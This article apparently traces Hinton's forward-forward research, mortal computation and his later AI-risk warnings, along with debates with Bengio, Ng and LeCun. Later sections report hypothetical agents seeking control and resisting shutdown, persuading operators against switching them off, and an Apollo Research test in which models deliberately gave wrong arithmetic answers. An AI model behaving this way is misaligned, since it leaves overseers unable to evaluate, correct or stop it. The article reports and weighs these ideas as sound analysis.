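| CIFAR-10, simple network | 50.27% (original), 61.93% (prototypes) | 62.53% | *Hyperspherical Forward-Forward with Prototypical Representations* |
| CIFAR-10, standard convolutional network | 29.85% | 90.08% | Yousefiramandi |
| CIFAR-10, network designed for forward-forward | 89.03% | 87.43% or 93.85% | Yousefiramandi |
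| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.87% | 61.8% | *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class Assignment* |

Backpropagation has two scores in the third row because Yousefiramandi trained the network with and without altered copies of the images. That choice alone changed the score by 6.4 points, more than many reported improvements in forward-forward, so comparisons between papers with different training setups are unreliable.

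Still, the criticism looks right. The gap has almost closed on easy tests, but it was about 12 points on Tiny-ImageNet in 2026. Another variant, in *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (2026), reached 50.38% there, which is hardly different. *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (Gong, Staszewski and Xu, 2025) was the first paper to apply the approach to the full ImageNet collection. Its network classified 51.58% of images correctly, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained with backpropagation. That gap of about 24 points is large, but the networks are different, so not all of it can be attributed to the learning method.

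Nobody has a full explanation. Yousefiramandi tested one plausible cause in a version of the method that gives each block of layers partial credit for what earlier blocks have achieved. If the early blocks already separate right labels from wrong ones, the later blocks have little left to correct. In one trained network, the later blocks lost 93% to 96% of their learning signal this way. Yousefiramandi's fixes made the deepest block of an eight-block network up to 45 times better at separating right labels from wrong ones, but they changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The network's design and the treatment of the training images affected accuracy far more.

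The better scores also support Hinton's theory of the brain less than they seem to. Yousefiramandi used backpropagation inside each block, gave every block the label, and describes the result as an engineering testbed, not a biological model. The prototype method does not use separate negative data. Much of the progress since 2022 has therefore come from dropping features that made the original algorithm attractive as an account of the cortex.

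### Boltzmann machines and sleep

Negative data go back to Hinton and Sejnowski's Boltzmann machine. Its units switch on and off at random, with odds that depend on the other units and the weights between them. Training alternates between two phases. In the "wake" phase, the data fix the states of some units while the others settle, and the machine records how often each pair is on together. In the "sleep" phase, the machine runs without data and records the same frequencies. Each weight then changes in proportion to its pair's wake frequency minus its sleep frequency.

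Suppose two units are on together 60% of the time in the wake phase and 40% in the sleep phase. With a step size of 0.1, the weight between them rises by 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.02. If they were on together more often in the sleep phase, the weight would fall. Learning stops when the patterns the machine produces by itself have the same statistics as the data. However, a large machine may need a very long time to settle before each measurement.

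Forward-forward still contrasts real data with false data but needs only one pass for each. Synced names a second predecessor, noise contrastive estimation, a 2010 statistical method that learns the structure of data by learning to distinguish it from artificial noise. SimCLR also relies on negative examples but needs backpropagation.

Hinton suggested that the brain might do the negative pass during sleep. He told Radical Ventures that most people who study learning algorithms don't wonder why we spend so much time asleep. He also cited an old theory by Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison that we dream to get rid of things we tend to believe but shouldn't, which would explain why we forget our dreams. In forward-forward terms, a dream would be negative data, and the sleeping brain would weaken the connections that made it seem real.

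Timing is a difficulty for the sleep hypothesis. In the experiments, positive and negative examples could alternate quickly, but a person is awake for about 16 hours at a stretch. An early draft of Hinton's paper reported that a network could learn from long runs of positive data followed by long runs of negative data it had generated itself. By the time he posted the paper in late December 2022, before the interview with Smith came out, he had been unable to reproduce this result and suspected a bug. He said that whether the two phases can be separated is probably the most important open question about the method as a model of biology.

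Sejnowski was Smith's next guest, in an episode released on 1 February 2023. Toph's Notes' *Terry Sejnowski on NeurIPS and the Future of AI* (2023) has a listener's machine-made transcript of a few clips from it. In them, Sejnowski describes the Boltzmann machine as a heated-up version of the Hopfield net, an earlier network that stores patterns and settles into the nearest one. "Heating" the network made its units fluctuate at random. Sejnowski explains the wake and sleep phases, says that one is subtracted from the other, and adds that Hinton "is coming back to that". He notes that people have wake and sleep cycles too.

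Sejnowski then says that the most important principle to take from nature is probably scaling. In the 1980s nobody knew what would happen if neural networks became a thousand or a million times larger, and it turned out that they "scale beautifully". He doesn't apply this remark to forward-forward, but it is less helpful to Hinton's case than his previous one, because the large networks that scaled well used backpropagation and nobody has yet shown the same for forward-forward.

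### Mortal computation

Hinton's other reason for wanting a new algorithm concerned hardware. An ordinary computer keeps software separate from the machine that runs it. Two chips of the same type follow instructions in exactly the same way, so a program or learned weights can move from one to the other. Hinton called this knowledge immortal because it survives the loss of any one machine. In mortal computation, the learned weights are useful only in the specific piece of hardware that learned them. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes Hinton's definition of a mortal computation as one that "dies with the hardware".

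Making every chip behave identically takes energy and precise manufacturing. Analog hardware, which represents numbers as continuously varying physical quantities, can need much less of both. Suppose an activity is a voltage of 2 volts and a weight is a conductance of 0.5 siemens, a measure of how easily current flows. The current is 2 × 0.5 = 1 ampere. This is the same multiplication as the first connection in the four-weight network described earlier, and currents that meet in a wire add up. But no two analog parts are quite alike. A conductance that should be 0.5 may be 0.47, and a unit may respond in a way that nobody has measured.

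Backpropagation has trouble with such hardware because it needs an accurate model of the forward pass to calculate its slopes. Forward-forward can use whatever activities the hardware produces. The weights adapt to the quirks of one device, so they would be wrong for any other. Hinton wrote that for a network with a trillion weights to run on a few watts, "mortal computation may be the only option".

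Measurements on digital computers don't support forward-forward as a way to save energy. *Beyond Backpropagation* found that it used 3 to 10 times as much energy as backpropagation because training took so much longer, though Hinton didn't expect it to do better on that hardware. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) is closer to his idea. It uses units that switch on and off at random, and estimates energy savings of 10 to 100 times with little loss of accuracy compared with ordinary forward-forward. It also reports that using forward-forward at all reduces accuracy negligibly on MNIST but by 10 to 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Whether mortal computation is worthwhile therefore depends on how much accuracy a device can lose.

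The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger questioned the comparison with biology. He told TechTalks that a learning procedure able to run on hardware with unknown details still separates software from hardware, which Hinton wanted to avoid. In an animal, genes direct the brain's growth and put a great deal of information into its connections before the animal starts learning from experience. Mortal computers might still work, but they would be less like brains than Hinton suggested.

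In mortal computation, a trained program can't be copied to other machines. A developer can write an ordinary program once and send it to a billion machines, but a billion mortal computers would each need their own training. Hinton compared them to a billion toddlers. He told Radical Ventures that one might buy a toaster with the power of GPT-3 for a few dollars and find it "remarkably stupid" at first, though it would learn over time. An old device could train its replacement, as a large network trains a small one in distillation, but the replacement would still have to learn from examples.

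Hinton thought the same limit applied to people. He dismissed the idea of becoming immortal by uploading oneself to a computer as nonsense, because the connection strengths in a person's brain are useless without that brain's exact wiring, timing and chemistry. He said that weights taken from someone else's brain wouldn't work at all in his own.

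## From learning research to warnings about AI risk

Two months after the January 2023 episode, Hinton was talking about AI quite differently. In March he told the CBS journalist Brook Silva-Braga that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less. When Silva-Braga asked whether AI could wipe out humanity, he said it was not inconceivable. On 1 May The New York Times reported that he had left Google.

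He made these warnings elsewhere, not on Smith's podcast.

### Leaving Google

The Times article gave some readers the impression that Hinton had left to criticise Google. He corrected this on Twitter the same day, writing that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly.

Hinton gave a less dramatic account of leaving Google in The Diary Of A CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025). He said he was 75, wanted to retire and was finding it harder to program. Wanting to speak freely affected only the exact timing, because he was due to appear at an MIT conference that week. Google had encouraged him to stay and work on safety. In 2020 he had talked to Smith mostly about brains, and in 2023 he had no company secret to reveal, so neither label fits well when GZERO Media's *The human cost of AI, with Geoffrey Hinton* calls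 him a tech evangelist turned whistleblower.

Hinton told The Diary Of A CEO that two things had changed his mind. One was PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny. The other was his work on mortal computation, which led him to see how much better digital machines are at sharing what they learn. He described himself to The New Yorker as "a kind of latecomer" to worrying about the risks.

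### The argument from shared weights

Hinton's argument starts with an advantage of digital computers. Many copies of one model can run on different machines. Each copy learns from different data and computes how its weights should change. The copies then average these changes and all apply the result.

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in two copies of a model. Training on chemistry papers would raise it by 0.04 in one copy, and training on court rulings would lower it by 0.01 in the other. The average change is +0.015, so both copies continue with 0.515. When the changes to every weight are averaged, each copy learns something from text that only the other has processed. Companies already train large models this way.

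Brains, being mortal computers, can't pool their knowledge like this. A teacher has to put knowledge into sentences, and the student has to change the connections in their brain until they can produce similar sentences. Hinton told The Diary Of A CEO that a sentence carries perhaps 100 bits and that people exchange about ten bits a second. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights has 16 trillion bits to share, which would take a speaker about 50,000 years at that rate.

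The comparison overstates the advantage, since bits in a weight aren't bits of knowledge. A short sentence can also teach a great deal to someone who already knows most of what it refers to. Adding copies brings diminishing returns. If each copy's change is a noisy estimate of the best one, averaging 100 independent estimates reduces the noise only tenfold. Copies of a public chatbot don't usually learn from each other during conversations, because developers fix the weights before release. Still, a model can take in far more text than any person could read in a lifetime, in large part because its copies can pool what they learn in training.

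In the forward-forward paper, Hinton accepted losing the ability to copy what a network has learned in exchange for cheap, low-power devices. By the spring of 2023, he thought that this ability, which mortal computers such as brains lack, was more important than low cost and low power use.

Faster sharing will let digital intelligence surpass ours only if the learning method is also good enough to turn all that data into ability. Hinton argued in May 2023 that this method might be better than the brain's. He estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had perhaps a trillion weights, compared with about 100 trillion connections in a brain, yet it held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He had made a similar point to Smith in 2020, when he called backpropagation too good for the brain. The evidence is suggestive, but GPT-4 also had vastly more text to learn from,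 and knowing many facts is only part of intelligence. Hinton acknowledged the uncertainty, saying "Nobody really knows what's going to happen" in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*.

### From greater intelligence to loss of control

Hinton often puts the last premise as a question, which Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes: how many examples do you know of a much smarter thing being controlled by a less smart one? The only example he offers is a mother being controlled by her baby. Evolution has given the mother instincts that make the baby's crying hard to ignore.

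This is weak as an argument from examples. The familiar cases involve people and other animals, whose drives came from evolution, and in none of them did the less intelligent side build the more intelligent one. The example of the mother and baby also shows that control depends on what the smarter party wants as well as how smart it is.

Hinton's better argument is about subgoals. An AI agent that can plan will break a task into steps, and having more control helps with almost any task. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to shorten its waiting list. The agent could do more with access to the budget and the staff rota, and it could do nothing if someone switched it off. It would therefore have a reason to gain that access and avoid being switched off, even if nobody had given it a desire for power. Hinton doesn't think an off switch solves the problem, because a system much better than people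 at persuasion could talk its operators out of using it.

This shows why an AI might seek control, but not that it would succeed. The AI would also have to pursue goals over long periods, its designers would have to fail to limit how it pursued them, and people would have to give it enough access to do harm. Companies are already building agents and connecting them to other software, so whether designers set those limits seems to matter most.

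There is some evidence that such limits can fail. On StarTalk, Hinton said a model might underperform on purpose to avoid being unplugged. He calls this the Volkswagen effect, after the cars that behaved differently during emissions tests. In 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research tested this by letting models discover that high scores in arithmetic would lead their developers to remove that ability. Some then gave wrong answers on purpose. The researchers had built the situation to bring out this behaviour, so the result is weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use, and deliberately failing an arithmetic test is much less serious than taking over. Still, the result makes it harder to assume that developers would notice a dangerous ability in time.

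Hinton often puts the chance that AI will wipe people out at 10 to 20%. He told The Diary Of A CEO that this was a gut feeling. Nobody can calculate the figure from the premises of his argument, and it's best read as his view that the risk is neither negligible nor overwhelming.

### Bengio, Ng and LeCun

Smith had discussed a pause in AI development with Bengio in April 2023, and nine days after the Times article he released an interview with Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner. Eye On A.I. has show notes and chapter headings for the three most relevant later episodes, with Bengio, Andrew Ng and LeCun. There are no known transcripts, so the guests' arguments are clearer from what they said elsewhere.

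Bengio's second episode that year, number 128, came out on 6 July. According to the show notes, he and Smith discussed extinction, society's growing dependence on AI, and why shutting AI down might become almost impossible. Bengio had made an argument similar to Hinton's in an essay that May, *How Rogue AIs May Arise*. He reasoned that brains are biological machines, so machines with human-level intelligence should be possible. A computer that could learn as well as a person would overtake people because of advantages such as memory and bandwidth. It could become dangerous if someone gave it a destructive goal, or if it adopted harmful subgoals while pursuing a harmless one.

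Corporations came up in the episode as a possible form of artificial intelligence. In a WNYC Studios interview, Bengio told the journalist David Remnick that corporations are a special kind of intelligence and that society uses laws to bring them back into line with its needs. For AI, he wanted rules that could adapt quickly, with experts rather than politicians working out the details.

Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group, used the same comparison to argue the opposite. In a Stanford lecture that summer, he said that people have plenty of experience controlling things far more powerful than any individual, such as corporations and states. He also pointed out that early aircraft killed people and engineers gradually made them safer. Episode 131, released on 26 July, has a chapter on the aviation analogy. According to the show notes, Ng also rejected the "paper clip argument",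 in which an AI whose goal is to make paper clips destroys everything else to make more, and discussed using AI against climate change.

The corporate comparison is less reassuring than Ng suggests. A corporation is made up of people who can refuse orders or report crimes, and regulators can understand what it is doing because they think about as fast as the people running it. Neither would necessarily be true of a superintelligent AI. The aviation analogy is also limited, since engineers could learn from plane crashes that didn't threaten humanity as a whole, and an AI catastrophe might. The analogy works well for the many smaller AI failures that are likely to come first.

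When Ng and Hinton talked in June 2023, before the episode, they agreed that AI scientists needed to reach a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists had, and that current models understand the world. But in October, Ng called the talk of an existential threat vastly exaggerated, as SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reported. He also suggested that large companies were encouraging the fear to get rules that would burden their open-source competitors. Hinton replied on X that his departure from Google didn't fit this theory, because he had left to speak freely about the threat. That is a fair answer about his motives, but it isn't evidence of how likely extinction is.

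LeCun's episode, number 150, came out two days later, on 2 November. In April he and Ng had opposed a six-month pause, in a discussion transcribed as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. He thought it was too early to make human-level AI safe when nobody knew how to build it, and asked how anyone could design seat belts for a car that didn't exist.

Yann LeCun made his case more fully in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from 2024. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and taken in about 20 megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10<sup>15</sup> bytes in total. That is about 50 times the text used to train a large language model, so he thought text alone would not produce human-level intelligence. He also argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. Social species such as chimpanzees and humans have that desire because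 they evolved to have it, while orangutans, which are nearly as clever and mostly solitary, do not. Developers could leave it out of AI and build in guardrails instead.

LeCun's point about text is about when machines will surpass people, since he expects them to do so eventually. His point about domination is a good reply to anyone who thinks a clever machine will want power for its own sake. It's a weaker reply to Hinton, whose hospital-style agent would seek control only because control is useful.

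Hinton told The Diary Of A CEO that he found both extremes unreasonable. LeCun puts the risk below 1%, while the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky is confident that superintelligence would kill everyone. Hinton has said on X that LeCun must be giving almost no weight to the views of equally qualified experts. Disagreement among such experts is a reason for LeCun, and anyone else with a firm view, to be less certain.

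Hinton and LeCun also disagree about open models. LeCun told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the greater danger was a few companies controlling everyone's information through proprietary AI, and he wanted developers to publish their weights. Hinton has compared publishing weights to selling nuclear weapons in a shop. The high cost of training keeps the most capable models away from most criminals, and publishing the weights removes that barrier.

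### Hinton's position in 2025 and 2026

In May 2023 Hinton predicted on Twitter that AI would surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence". Two years later he told CBS (2025) that AI had developed even faster than he had expected. But his forecast hardly changed. In June 2025 he told The Diary Of A CEO that superintelligence was probably 10 to 20 years away, though it might come sooner. According to Kantrowitz's show notes for the 2026 interview *AI Pioneer Geoffrey Hinton*, he said it could arrive sooner than many people expect.

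He expects AI to replace routine intellectual work, just as machines replaced manual labour. He gave The Diary Of A CEO the example of his niece, who answers complaints to a health service. Answering a letter used to take her 25 minutes, and with a chatbot it takes five, so one person can do the work of five. In health care this might mean more care, because people would use more of it if it were cheaper. He thinks most other fields will need fewer workers, and he has advised people to train as plumbers.

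Hinton's record of predicting AI's effect on jobs is a reason for caution. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, perhaps ten. Radiologists are still in demand, and in 2025 he told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and been wrong about the timing, but not the direction.

Hinton's view that models understand what they are saying goes back at least to the robot arm he described to Smith in 2020. In 2023 he told Rothman, in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, that large models were much more like people than like computer programs. He has since argued that they may have subjective experiences. His usual example is a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm. If someone puts a prism in front of the camera, the chatbot points to one side of an object instead of at it. Once it learns about the prism, it can say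 that it had the subjective experience of the object being off to one side. Hinton thinks it would be using the words exactly as people do. Critics can reply that using the words correctly doesn't prove that the chatbot has experiences. His warning doesn't depend on this dispute, because an agent could plan to avoid being switched off whether or not it felt anything.

He has also changed his mind about slowing AI development. He didn't sign the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it unrealistic, and later that year he told Rothman that it was far too late to stop AI. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The notes to *How can we prevent AI from becoming a menace?* (2026) describe him as wanting to put the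 brakes on development until people know they can control AI.

Hinton hopes people could build AI that cares about them. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should try to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would protect people even after it became much more intelligent than them. He didn't know how to do this technically. He also doubts that competition will produce such systems, because companies have a duty to maximise profits for their shareholders. He has proposed that countries set up institutes to work on making AI benevolent, and Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* records him raising the idea again. He thinks rival governments could share this research because none of them wants to lose control to AI, and they could do so without revealing how to make it more intelligent.

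LeCun replied on LinkedIn that the proposal was a simplified version of what he had been saying for years. He wanted to build AI that could pursue only the goals people gave it, within fixed guardrails such as submission to humans and empathy. Hinton and LeCun therefore agree that an AI's motives matter more than its intelligence. LeCun treats building in the right motives as an engineering problem that people will solve as they go, while Hinton thinks they may have only one chance to get it right.
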